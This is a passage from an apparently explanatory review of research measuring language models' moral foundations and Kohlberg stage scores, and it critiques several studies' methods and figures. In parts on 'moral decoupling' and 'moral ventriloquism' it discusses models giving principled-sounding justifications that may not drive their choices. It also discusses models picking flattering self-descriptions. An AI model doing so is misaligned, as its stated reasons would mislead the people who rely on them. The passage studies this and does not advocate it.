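It is harder to rule out that the models exaggerate distinctions people already make. Suppose people rate a care vignette 3.0 and a loyalty vignette 1.5, and a model that uses more of the scale rates them 3.5 and 1.0. The differences are +0.5 and −0.5, even though the model ranks them in the same order as people do. Kirgis found that the models ranked the foundations roughly as people do, and that most of them gave violations of mere social norms an average rating near 0. Comparing only vignettes that people rated equally wrong would show whether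 the models give loyalty less weight than people do.

Models also differed by company. OpenAI's models gave loyalty violations especially low ratings. Kirgis reduced all the ratings to a two-dimensional map, on which the main axis mostly reflected loyalty and the other contrasted purity with fairness and liberty. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo clustered at one end of the loyalty axis. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the average American than the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' written explanations differed similarly. Those from xAI's models used the language of care and fairness less often than those from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's.

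For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller and earlier ones, with more emphasis on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. This does not show that size causes the change, because a newer model usually also differs from its predecessor in training data and post-training. Kirgis also had only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI.

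Kirgis describes the overall pattern as a liberal slant. This is reasonable given how American liberals and conservatives differ on the MFQ, but the baseline is an average of all Americans. A comparison with liberals alone might show a much smaller tilt, or none.

### How stable the profiles are

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested whether a model's profile stays the same when it retakes the test (*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2026). They gave six models the same 90 vignettes five times within five hours, in a different order each time. Although the conference was in 2026, the models are from roughly the same generation as those Kirgis tested.

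The table shows each model's gap between individualizing and binding foundations on the 0-to-4 scale, followed by intraclass correlations. These estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between vignettes rather than changes between runs. A value of 1 would mean the ratings repeated perfectly.

| Model | Gap | Repeatability, all vignettes | Loyalty only | Purity only |
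|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Grok 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

All six models rated violations of care and fairness more severely than violations of the binding foundations. Averaged across models, fairness violations received the highest rating, 2.86, and loyalty violations the lowest, 1.50. (The paper's discussion says that liberty was lowest, which contradicts its own results.)

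Loyalty ratings were much less repeatable than purity ratings in every model, but they did not necessarily change more between runs. If a model rates nearly every loyalty vignette 1 or 2, the ratings vary so little that a few one-point changes can bring the correlation close to 0. This may partly explain Gemini's correlation of 0.05.

The procedure may also have made the models look more consistent than they are in normal use. Oliver and colleagues told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning. They also report a temperature of 0, although they used public chat windows, which do not normally let users set the temperature.

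The gaps in the table are not measured against human ratings, so they don't show whether a model tilts toward care and fairness more than people do. DeepSeek V3 has the second-largest gap, but Kirgis found DeepSeek's models relatively close to people. Both results can be true if people also rate the care and fairness vignettes as considerably worse than the others.

### MFQ results from 2026

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the 30-item MFQ and six other questionnaires to nine models in April 2026. The models included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which were among the newest, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered five times in English and five times in Chinese.

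Shao and colleagues found that the models generally scored higher on fairness and care than on loyalty, authority and purity, and that their average purity score was below the midpoint of the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity. The familiar ordering therefore still held in 2026, but the study compared the models with people only on personality, so it does not show whether the gap between the two groups of foundations is larger in models than in people.

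Missing answers make the binding scores harder to interpret. The prompt allowed a model to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, and Shao and colleagues asked up to five times before recording an item as unanswered. In the end, 27 percent of the loyalty answers and 22 percent of the purity answers were missing. They averaged the remaining answers, so if a model skips the item about pride in its country's history, its loyalty score is based on a different set of questions than a person's.

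Repeated runs gave similar answers, but of the seven questionnaires the MFQ was the most sensitive to a change in the instructions. The researchers used the second version of the instructions two months after the first, so model updates could explain some of the difference.

### Why earlier models looked conservative

The results seemed to point the other way in 2023, when Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM (*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*). Most of the models scored closest to conservative respondents when the prompt did not mention politics.

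They measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences between a model's score and a group's average on each of the five foundations. A distance of 0 would be a perfect match. The three human groups were anonymous internet users, American college students and South Korean college students. These are the distances for the American students.

| Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
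| GPT-3 Babbage | 7.37 | 4.52 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.53 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | 4.83 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | 3.87 | 2.62 | 2.90 |
| PaLM | 4.38 | 1.53 | 2.10 |

Three of the five models were closer to American moderates than to American conservatives. The conservative label comes from finding each model's closest match among all nine groups, and some of the margins were very small. PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives, at a distance of 0.90, but Korean moderates were at 0.93. DaVinci2 was 1.23 from the conservative internet users and 1.48 from the moderate ones, a difference of 0.05 points per foundation. The internet users had also rated only 15 considerations for relevance, whereas the models answered all 30 items. DaVinci3, the newest GPT-3 version in the study, was closest to Korean moderates.

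Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the training data might lean slightly conservative or include completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. A simpler possibility is that the models' profiles were flat. Conservatives rate all five foundations about equally, so a model that rates everything high, or hardly distinguishes between the items, will tend to resemble them.

The following profiles are invented to test this idea. The liberal and conservative rows follow the pattern that Graham, Haidt and Nosek described, and the distances use Abdulhai and colleagues' method.

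| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.97 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Conservatives | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Everything rated high | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Random answers, on average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
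| Everything rated low | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Liberal profile plus 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.97 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

A model that rates every foundation high comes out closer to the conservatives than to the liberals, and so does one that answers at random. With these numbers, a flat profile is closer to the conservatives if its ratings are above about 2.1 and closer to the liberals if they are below.

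The last row shows that a profile can be closer in distance to the conservatives' than to the liberals' without being flat. This model's profile has the same shape as the liberals', with the same ranking of foundations and the same gap, but every rating is 1.2 points higher.

Shao and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting distance and shape separately. For shape they use 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two profiles. This measure is 0 for the liberals and the last row, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. But the correlation is undefined for a completely flat profile, and for a nearly flat one, tiny differences determine the result. No formula can distinguish a model that gives all five foundations equal weight from one that ignores what the items say, so an attention check is needed. Some of the models that failed one in Andersen and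 Dichas's study gave flat answers that looked almost human on average.

DaVinci2, the model that most closely matched conservative internet users, fits the flat-profile explanation well. Abdulhai and colleagues report that it weighted the five foundations fairly evenly, though fairness and care were still highest and authority lowest.

The method may have made the smaller models' results less reliable. To show the required format, each prompt included an example such as "The sky is blue" with one of the six ratings, chosen at random. A weak model might copy that rating, which would produce a profile like the random one in the table. Consistent with this, Babbage was far from most groups, and conservatives were often just the least distant. The explanation is less certain for PaLM, which was close to several groups.

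Most of the reversal since 2023 therefore comes from how researchers measured the models. Abdulhai and colleagues used the MFQ, absolute distances and groups divided by politics, while Kirgis used vignettes, signed differences and a national average. The models themselves probably changed somewhat too, because a nearly even profile like DaVinci2's would not produce the pattern that Kirgis found.

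The two studies' findings on size also seem to conflict. DaVinci2 was much larger than Babbage and Curie and closer to people than either, whereas the larger models in Kirgis's study were further from people. Perhaps greater capability first made models more like people by allowing them to answer the questions coherently, and later models then developed a distinct profile.

### Where the tilt might come from

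One possible source of this tilt is the text that models learn from. Oliver and colleagues point out that it contains a disproportionate amount of secular, Western writing. When they asked their six models to describe the outlook behind their answers, 21 of 30 responses described a politically progressive outlook and 24 described a secular humanist one.

In Shao and colleagues' study, asking the same models questions in Chinese instead of English tended to raise their scores on loyalty, authority and purity and lower their scores on fairness. This is some evidence that training text influences the scores, since the models may have drawn on writing with different moral emphases when answering in Chinese. But the translation could also have changed what the items meant, and post-training may work differently in each language.

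Training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-3 also learned from large amounts of internet text, but DaVinci2's profile was nearly even. Newer models also have information about loyalty. In an experiment described in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted loyalty in others but rarely favoured it themselves. The models considered someone who witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. They said that reporting the crime was right, and that they would report it, more than 90 percent of the time on average. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the offender was close to them.

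A second possible explanation is post-training. Developers train models to avoid harmful and unfair output, which could easily make them stricter about cruelty and discrimination. The differences that Kirgis found between companies fit this explanation, since companies probably differ more in their post-training than in the web pages they collect. Another hint is that DaVinci3, which Abdulhai and colleagues believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was closer than DaVinci2 to American and Korean liberals, though no closer to the liberal internet users. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models may differ in other ways too.

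Training against harm can explain why models judge cruelty more severely than people do, but it doesn't obviously explain why they judge disloyalty less severely.

Comparing the same model before and after post-training is a better test. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this by examining the internal activity of seven pairs of open models. All seven models already distinguished the five foundations before post-training. The effects of post-training varied. It sharpened the distinction for care in one Llama model and for purity in a Mistral model, and weakened it for all five foundations in one Qwen model. But a model can recognise loyalty without giving it much weight, so these results do not show when the tilt in the ratings appears.

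*Value Drifts* (2025) traces how the stances that models express change during post-training. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences between answers changed the stances little. The same base model also developed different stances depending on which examples it learned from. The experiment did not use moral foundations, but it suggests that researchers looking for the source of the tilt should examine the example answers as well as the training on human feedback.

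Kirgis raises a third possibility, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty. Developers train models to be honest, and the employee who jokes about his company's bad year is also telling the truth. The MFQ has a similar item, which says that people should be loyal to family members even when they have done something wrong. A model that values honesty might excuse the employee and reject that item without objecting to loyalty itself.

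This would explain why loyalty shows the largest difference, which the other two explanations do not. The whistleblowing experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because reporting a burglary or an assault also protects victims and upholds the law. People might also say that reporting is right but expect others to stay silent. The researchers asked only four people whether the crime in 80 of the scenarios should be reported, and used their answers to check the models' predictions of human behaviour.

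Kirgis did not test the honesty explanation, but researchers could do so with the vignettes. Some disloyal acts reveal a truth, as the employee's joke does, while others reveal nothing, such as leaving a struggling team to join its rival. If honesty is the cause, models should be more lenient than people mainly about the acts that reveal something. The cause must be broader if the gap between models and people is the same for both kinds of act. Testing a model on the same vignettes before post-training and after each stage of it would then show whether the leniency was there from the start.

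## What stage scoring finds in models

Language models get very different stage scores depending on how researchers test them. On the Defining Issues Test (DIT), where a model ranks ready-made considerations, scores have ranged from chance to about the level of graduate students. When models write their own justifications, a language model acting as judge places most of those justifications in Stages 5 and 6, which few people reach.

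### From chance to graduate student on the DIT

Tanmay and colleagues gave the DIT to seven models in 2023. Google's PaLM-2 did not answer the story about an escaped prisoner, so the table compares the models on the eight stories that all seven answered. Random ranking would give an average P-score of about 31 on these stories.

| Model | P-score, eight stories |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
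| Llama2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | 52.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |

Scores did not consistently rise with model size or release date. Llama2-Chat, which was less than half the size of GPT-3, scored more than 20 points higher, and ChatGPT's score fell between December 2022 and July 2023.

With the prisoner story included, GPT-4 averaged 55.7, within the range of 53 to 63 reported for graduate students. But people earned those scores on the original DIT stories, while four of the models' nine stories were new. On the five original stories alone, Khandelwal and colleagues' English results average 55.6 for GPT-4, 39.6 for ChatGPT and 38.4 for Llama2-Chat. GPT-4 is still within the graduate student range, but the other two fall just short of the 40 to 46 typical of college students.

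GPT-4's scores also varied widely between stories. It scored 87.1 out of 90 on a story about a principal who might shut down a student newspaper, but only 30.7 on the prisoner story, where chance is 25. In another low-scoring story, an employer must decide whether to hire a member of a minority when the community is prejudiced. Every model favored hiring, but the considerations they ranked highest mostly appealed to personal interests. A model can therefore reach a verdict that many people would call principled and still get a low P-score.

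A model that scores low on one story may still be capable of post-conventional reasoning about it. In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave ChatGPT a short version of the DIT, on which it scored 45.8, slightly below the median of 50 for 1,596 undergraduates. ChatGPT said that a neighbour who recognised the escaped prisoner should report him, citing the need to uphold the law. Han then had it draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and apply them to the story. ChatGPT now said that she should not report him, citing rehabilitation and the need to balance justice with mercy. This was a single conversation, and the letter is a well-known defence of breaking unjust laws, so ChatGPT may simply have followed the hint.

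### The same dilemmas in other languages

Khandelwal and colleagues translated the nine stories into five more languages and tested three models.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | not tested |

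The lowest scores are in Hindi and Swahili, for which models have less training text. ChatGPT in Hindi and Llama2-Chat in Swahili did no better than chance. ChatGPT probably could not follow a long task in Hindi well enough to express any steady preference, so its score does not show that it becomes more selfish in that language. Llama2-Chat sometimes answered Swahili prompts in English, which also suggests trouble with the language.

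Even GPT-4's scores on individual stories varied a lot between languages. Its P-score on the Heinz dilemma was 64.0 in English, 34.3 in Chinese and 27.0 in Hindi. Translation may account for part of this. Khandelwal and colleagues used Google's software to translate both the prompts and the replies, although native speakers checked the translated stories.

GPT-4's P-scores in English and Russian differ by 2.4 points, yet its verdicts in those two languages disagreed more than in most other language pairs. Someone who saw only the P-scores would not know that GPT-4 was giving Russian speakers different advice. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the model picked up different cultural values from Russian text.

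### Newer chatbots on the DIT-2

*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026) tested four chatbots in August 2025 with the DIT-2, a revised test with five newer stories. Each chatbot took the full test ten times. The table shows the average scores, including N2, which also accounts for the ratings of the considerations.

| Chatbot | Personal interests | Maintaining norms | P-score | N2 |
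|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

In each row, the first three scores add up to 100. The chatbots therefore seem never to have ranked a meaningless consideration among their top four, so they pass the test's check for careless reading. Their P-scores were also fairly steady, typically varying by one to three points between runs.

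Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 scored at the top of the graduate-student range from the original DIT or just above it, while Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 4o scored near the middle. The comparison is loose because the stories are different and because scores generally rise with education but not consistently, according to *Moral reasoning development*, which gives DIT-2 norms from 73,740 people.

Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4, while ChatGPT 5 scored higher than ChatGPT 4o. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments during training constrained Claude 4.1, but they could not test this because they had no access to its training.

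### Free-text answers and the top of the scale

The chatbots scored below the maximum on the DIT. Models came much closer to the maximum in a study by Kasat and colleagues, who had 13 models write answers to six dilemmas and used a model judge to assign the stages. Besides Heinz, the dilemmas concern a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, stolen food, a broken promise and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. The prompts asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or the answer of a moral philosopher.

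The judge put 86 percent of the answers in Stages 5 and 6.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human estimate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models' average stage scores ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode. Larger models tended to score higher, but even Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17.

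The three kinds of prompt also gave similar average scores, with 5.20 for direct answers, 5.48 for step-by-step answers and 5.61 for answers given as a philosopher. Kasat and colleagues conclude that prompting has no significant effect. With only 13 models, however, a test can easily miss a real difference, and the 0.41 gap between direct and philosopher answers is large when all the models' averages fit within a single stage.

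The human percentages are less reliable than they look. Kasat and colleagues estimated them from the general literature and from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment did not measure Kohlberg's stages. Better data would probably make the contrast larger, since Kohlberg's researchers found almost no Stage 6 reasoning. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook figure based on a study that followed boys into adulthood, also shows little Stage 5 reasoning.

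A bigger problem is that people and models took different tests. Trained coders scored the people from long interviews, while a model judge scored the models from short written answers. If the model judge scored short answers from ordinary adults, it might put many of them at Stage 5 as well. Kasat and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how much of the difference between people and models comes from the scoring.

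### Recomputing the difference from people

To measure how far the models' stages differ from people's, Kasat and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p(s) is the models' share of answers at stage s, q(s) is the human share and m(s) is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ p(s) log₂[p(s)/m(s)] + ½ Σ q(s) log₂[q(s)/m(s)].

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At Stage 4, for example, the shares are 0.10 and 0.50, so m is 0.30. With the percentages in the table, the first sum is 0.37 and the second is 0.34. Their average gives a divergence of 0.36.

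The paper reports a mean divergence of 0.71 across 13 models. One of its figures shows a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across models, while another shows every model above 0.60, so they cannot both be right. The pooled answers have a divergence of 0.36, which does not directly contradict the 0.71, because the mean of separate divergences can be higher than the divergence of the pooled answers. Other numbers in the paper also disagree. The stage percentages imply an average stage of 5.12, but the mean of the 13 models' averages is 5.38. The appendix shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11 percent each, which would be less than 2 percent of all answers, not 10 percent.

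If every answer were instead at Stage 5 or 6, in proportions that average 5.38, the pooled divergence would be about 0.61, much closer to the paper's higher figures. The percentages and the results for individual models therefore seem to come from different versions of the data. This does not undermine the main finding, because answers in the top two stages make up at least 86 percent of the total in one version and close to 100 percent in the other.

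The judges matter more because all three (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3) are post-trained models themselves and may share a bias towards principled-sounding language. Their similar averages do not rule this out. Kasat and colleagues reply that the judges have different architectures, but the judges may still have had similar training. The main judge's confidence was also higher for answers at Stages 5 and 6 (0.87 on average) than at Stages 3 and 4 (0.71). Kasat and colleagues take this to mean that the scoring is most reliable at the highest stages, but a judge biased towards high stages would also have high confidence there.

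### Rigidity or a ceiling?

Kasat and colleagues argue that the models are rigid because their stages hardly change between dilemmas. They cite intraclass correlations above 0.90 for every model and say the figure for people is usually well below 0.60. On this view, a model that gives the same kind of answer to every dilemma isn't really reasoning about them.

The correlation does not support that conclusion. According to the appendix, it treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, and it uses a version of the statistic that ignores differences between the dilemmas' average scores. Suppose three models score 4, 4.5 and 5 on one dilemma and 5, 5.5 and 6 on another. Every model scores a full stage higher on the second dilemma, but the correlation is a perfect 1 because the differences between the models are the same. A high value means that some models consistently score above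 others. It does not measure whether a model treats the dilemmas alike. The calculation also produces one number for the whole group, so it is unclear where the values for individual models came from, such as the DeepSeek V3.1 correlation that one figure's caption describes as notably low.

The average stages are better evidence. They differ only slightly, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. But a ceiling effect would also produce similar averages, because the scale puts almost any appeal to rights or dignity at Stage 5 or above. Models could therefore get nearly the same score on every dilemma without ignoring the differences between them.

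Two other results fit a ceiling effect better than rigidity. First, the models' choices varied greatly between dilemmas. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, nearly all followed it in the doctor's case, and they split on the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. Second, scores on the DIT, which leaves more room for high scores, also differ widely between stories. GPT-4's, for example, ranged from 30.7 to 87.1. The DIT result is only indirect evidence, because some of the variation comes from the considerations offered with each story and GPT-4 was not one of the 13 models.

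Models can also give lower-stage answers when prompted to. In *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, Kim, Hong and Kim (2026) wrote prompts for different Kohlberg stages and used the DIT to check that the models' answers matched. The high stages in Kasat and colleagues' study are therefore a default that prompting can change.

A fairer test of rigidity would use problems that call for different kinds of reasoning. Most adults would explain visiting a sick friend by talking about the friendship, and a model that appealed to universal human dignity would be missing something. If models did that across many such problems, the evidence that they are rigid would be much stronger.

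### When the justification and the choice do not match

Some models justified their answers at Stage 5 or 6 but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with Stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling". It was most common in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least common in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Across all the models, the association between stage and choice was 0.61 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

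This could be an important finding, because if a model argues that life matters more than property and then says that Heinz should let his wife die, its argument had no influence on its answer. But the study does not show that this happened, because it assigns stages to the choices themselves and its figures count breaking the rule as the principled choice. Kohlberg held that any stage can support either choice. A model could give a Stage 5 argument for obeying the law, such as that people who take part in making laws owe it to each other to obey them even when obeying is hard. The problem is especially clear in the doctor's dilemma, where following the rule presumably means telling the patient the truth, which many philosophers would defend on principle.

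Cramér's V shows that choices and stages are associated to some extent, but not that a particular argument supports the choice that follows it. A better method would be to hide each model's choice, ask readers which choice the argument supports, and count how often they guess wrong. Kasat and colleagues suggest a different test, in which the answer that sounds most principled is not the one that follows logically. This would identify models that choose impressive language over the correct conclusion.

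### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues use the term "moral ventriloquism" to explain their results. They suggest that models learn from post-training how mature moral reasoning sounds, without the development that produces such reasoning in people. Raters reward answers that mention rights, dignity and the prevention of harm, so a model learns to use this language whenever it responds to a dilemma.

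*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) gives some independent support for the first step. In the study, 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sorted statements typical of each stage by how morally sophisticated they seemed, and put the stages in the order Kohlberg's theory predicts. People who rate a model's answers would probably recognise the higher-stage ones too, and might prefer them. We would expect the same if higher-stage arguments really are better, so this does not show that the models' reasoning is hollow.

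The lack of a human-like development does not prove the ventriloquism claim either. People also learn moral language from others, and an argument can be sound however the speaker learned it. The claim depends on whether the stated reasons help determine the model's choice. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that answering this would require evidence about what happens inside a model.

The high scores also raise a worry about circularity. Descriptions of Stages 5 and 6 closely resemble what post-training aims for, so a high score may show only that the scale and the training reward the same things. In that case, the scores would not show whether the reasoning is real or borrowed. If those stages also favour a political outlook, the overlap would extend to politics.

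They reply by citing models with unusual training. They say that Qwen3-30B Coder, which they believe received less moral training, has a sparser moral vocabulary and scores at lower stages, while the reasoning models reach the highest stages with a distinct vocabulary. They think this separates the effects of moral training from those of reasoning.

Their averages do not support this. Qwen3-30B Coder and DeepSeek R1, one of the two reasoning models they cite, both average 5.33. Six other models score lower than the coding model, including GPT-4o at 5.22 and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size from the same company, at 5.00. The type of training also had no significant overall effect in their analysis. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be much more informative, but they did not test a model trained only to predict text.

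### Models in the role of teachers

Human raters reach a partly similar result. *EMNLP*, the 2025 study of models playing teachers, gave 14 models 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to keep a student's secret or report it under school rules. Nine education experts read each answer and decided its level by majority. Their agreement was good, at about 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

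The experts first chose one of Kohlberg's six stages and then converted it to a three-point scale, with 1 for pre-conventional, 2 for conventional and 3 for post-conventional. A model's score is the average across all 88 dilemmas:

score = 1 × (share at level 1) + 2 × (share at level 2) + 3 × (share at level 3).

A score of 2.68 on this scale is therefore high. If none of a model's answers are pre-conventional, this score means 68 percent are post-conventional and 32 percent are conventional.

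The study's best evidence about the effect of reasoning comes from Qwen3-235B, because it compares the same model with and without private reasoning before it answers, rather than comparing different models. Turning reasoning on raised the model's score from 2.68 to 2.81, equivalent to about 11 of the 88 answers moving up from conventional to post-conventional.

It is still only weak evidence. *EMNLP* calls the increase significant but reports no test for it. If one treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, though a test that matched the answers dilemma by dilemma could give a different figure. The starting scores are also puzzling. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B scores exactly the same in English and Chinese on all five types of dilemma, which suggests that someone may have copied one set of results into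 the wrong table.

The broader claim that reasoning models score higher is even weaker. *EMNLP* reports a significant difference in English between seven reasoning models and seven others (p = 0.018). The same test on the paper's 14 overall scores gives p ≈ 0.3, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Language had a much larger effect. Five models scored about 2.0 in English and between 2.8 and 3.0 in Chinese. The experts put all 88 of DeepSeek-V3's English answers at the conventional level and nearly all of its Chinese answers at the post-conventional level. *EMNLP* attributes such differences to cultural norms in the training data. DeepSeek-V3's shift seems too abrupt for that explanation, especially since other Chinese models scored about the same in both languages. Differences in the form or length of the answers may have influenced the experts.

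### One model, three different results

DeepSeek-R1 has taken all three kinds of test, and its results are hard to reconcile.

| Test | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DIT, P-score | 35 | 29 |
| Teacher dilemmas, 1 to 3 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| Six classic dilemmas, 1 to 6 | 5.33 | not tested |

The DIT scores come from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), which concludes that the model's moral reasoning lies between self-preservation and social convention. For comparison, random ranking gives about 31 on the nine stories that Tanmay and colleagues used. Kasat and colleagues would put the same model well into the post-conventional range. Scores are higher in English on the DIT but higher in Chinese on the teacher dilemmas.

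One possible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 is better at writing principled arguments than at picking out principled considerations from a list. Rest and colleagues expected the reverse of people, who find it easier to recognise a good reason than to produce one. The model may instead have had trouble with the ranking format, since a score near chance can come from confusion as well as from a preference for lower stages. In either case, the stage depends on the test and the language as well as the model, so it would be wrong to describe DeepSeek-R1 simply as a Stage 5 model.

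### What a score near the ceiling can still show

A high average stage shows that a model can state a general principle and does not usually justify its answers by appealing to punishment or personal gain. Stage scores would help spot a model that did, but they hardly distinguish between current models.

Nearly all the variation among Kasat and colleagues' 13 models is in how their answers split between Stages 5 and 6. Qwen3-32B's answers were all at Stage 5, and those of Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode were all at Stage 6. Kohlberg dropped Stage 6 from his scoring manual, so the models differ mainly on the least well-established part of the scale. The distinction may also depend on wording, since for nearly every model, all the Stage 6 answers contained words typical of that stage. A model that often mentions human dignity could therefore score higher than one that more often mentions rights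 and social contracts, even if their arguments are equally good, because the scores would partly reflect content.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout have the same average stage score, 5.22, but this does not show whether they appeal to the same values. Stage scores barely vary between models, so they cannot track large differences in what the models value.

The DIT is slightly more informative because it also reports where the remaining points go. Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 have almost the same P-score, but Claude 4 gave 20.6 percent of its points to personal interests and 16.4 percent to maintaining norms, which covers laws and institutions, compared with 14.8 and 21.4 percent for ChatGPT 5. Both differences are statistically significant. Han and Chua say in their text that ChatGPT 5 scored higher on personal interests, but their averages show the opposite. The personal-interests score combines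 self-interest with affection for people close to one, so Claude 4's extra points could come from either, and only the individual considerations it ranked could show which.

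## The same models measured with both frameworks

Foundation profiles and stage scores mostly come from separate studies with different models and prompts. Researchers have to apply both frameworks to the same models to find out whether the profiles and scores are related. A group at New York University that includes W. Russell Neuman and Chad Coleman has done this several times.

### Asking models to describe themselves

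In January 2025, Neuman, Coleman and Manan Shah showed six models both frameworks. They asked each model to rank the five foundations by importance in its own ethical reasoning, and to estimate what share of its decisions fell at each of Kohlberg's stages. The models also made estimates for people. Every model ranked care or fairness first, and five of the six ranked purity last. All six described their own moral reasoning as more sophisticated than that of a typical person.

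The models took neither the MFQ nor the DIT, so these results show only how they describe themselves. This matters most for the stages, because DIT respondents do not know which stage a consideration represents, while these models were given the whole scale, from avoiding punishment to universal principles, and could identify the flattering answer. The models' estimates for people probably repeat descriptions of Kohlberg's findings in their training data, so the difference between their estimates for themselves and for people is not evidence that models reason better.

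Neither a high nor a low score on a moral foundation makes a model look better, but the models' self-rankings were unstable. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models in July to rank their own moral foundations.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
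| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Care and fairness still came first and second for every model, but four of the seven now put purity third. GPT-4o explained that purity involves self-regulation and long-term ethical striving. The study's description of purity mentions self-discipline and self-improvement, which sound more appealing than the MFQ's purity items, one of which is about chastity. The lower ranks may therefore depend on how researchers describe the foundations.

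### Do the rankings show a political lean?

Neuman and colleagues emailed their early results to Haidt, who replied, "Amazing, they all lean left." They agree that most models do, but they think this results from the models reasoning about the general good. A model has no gender, class or ethnicity, so unless prompted otherwise, it looks for the best outcome for everyone concerned. They compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be.

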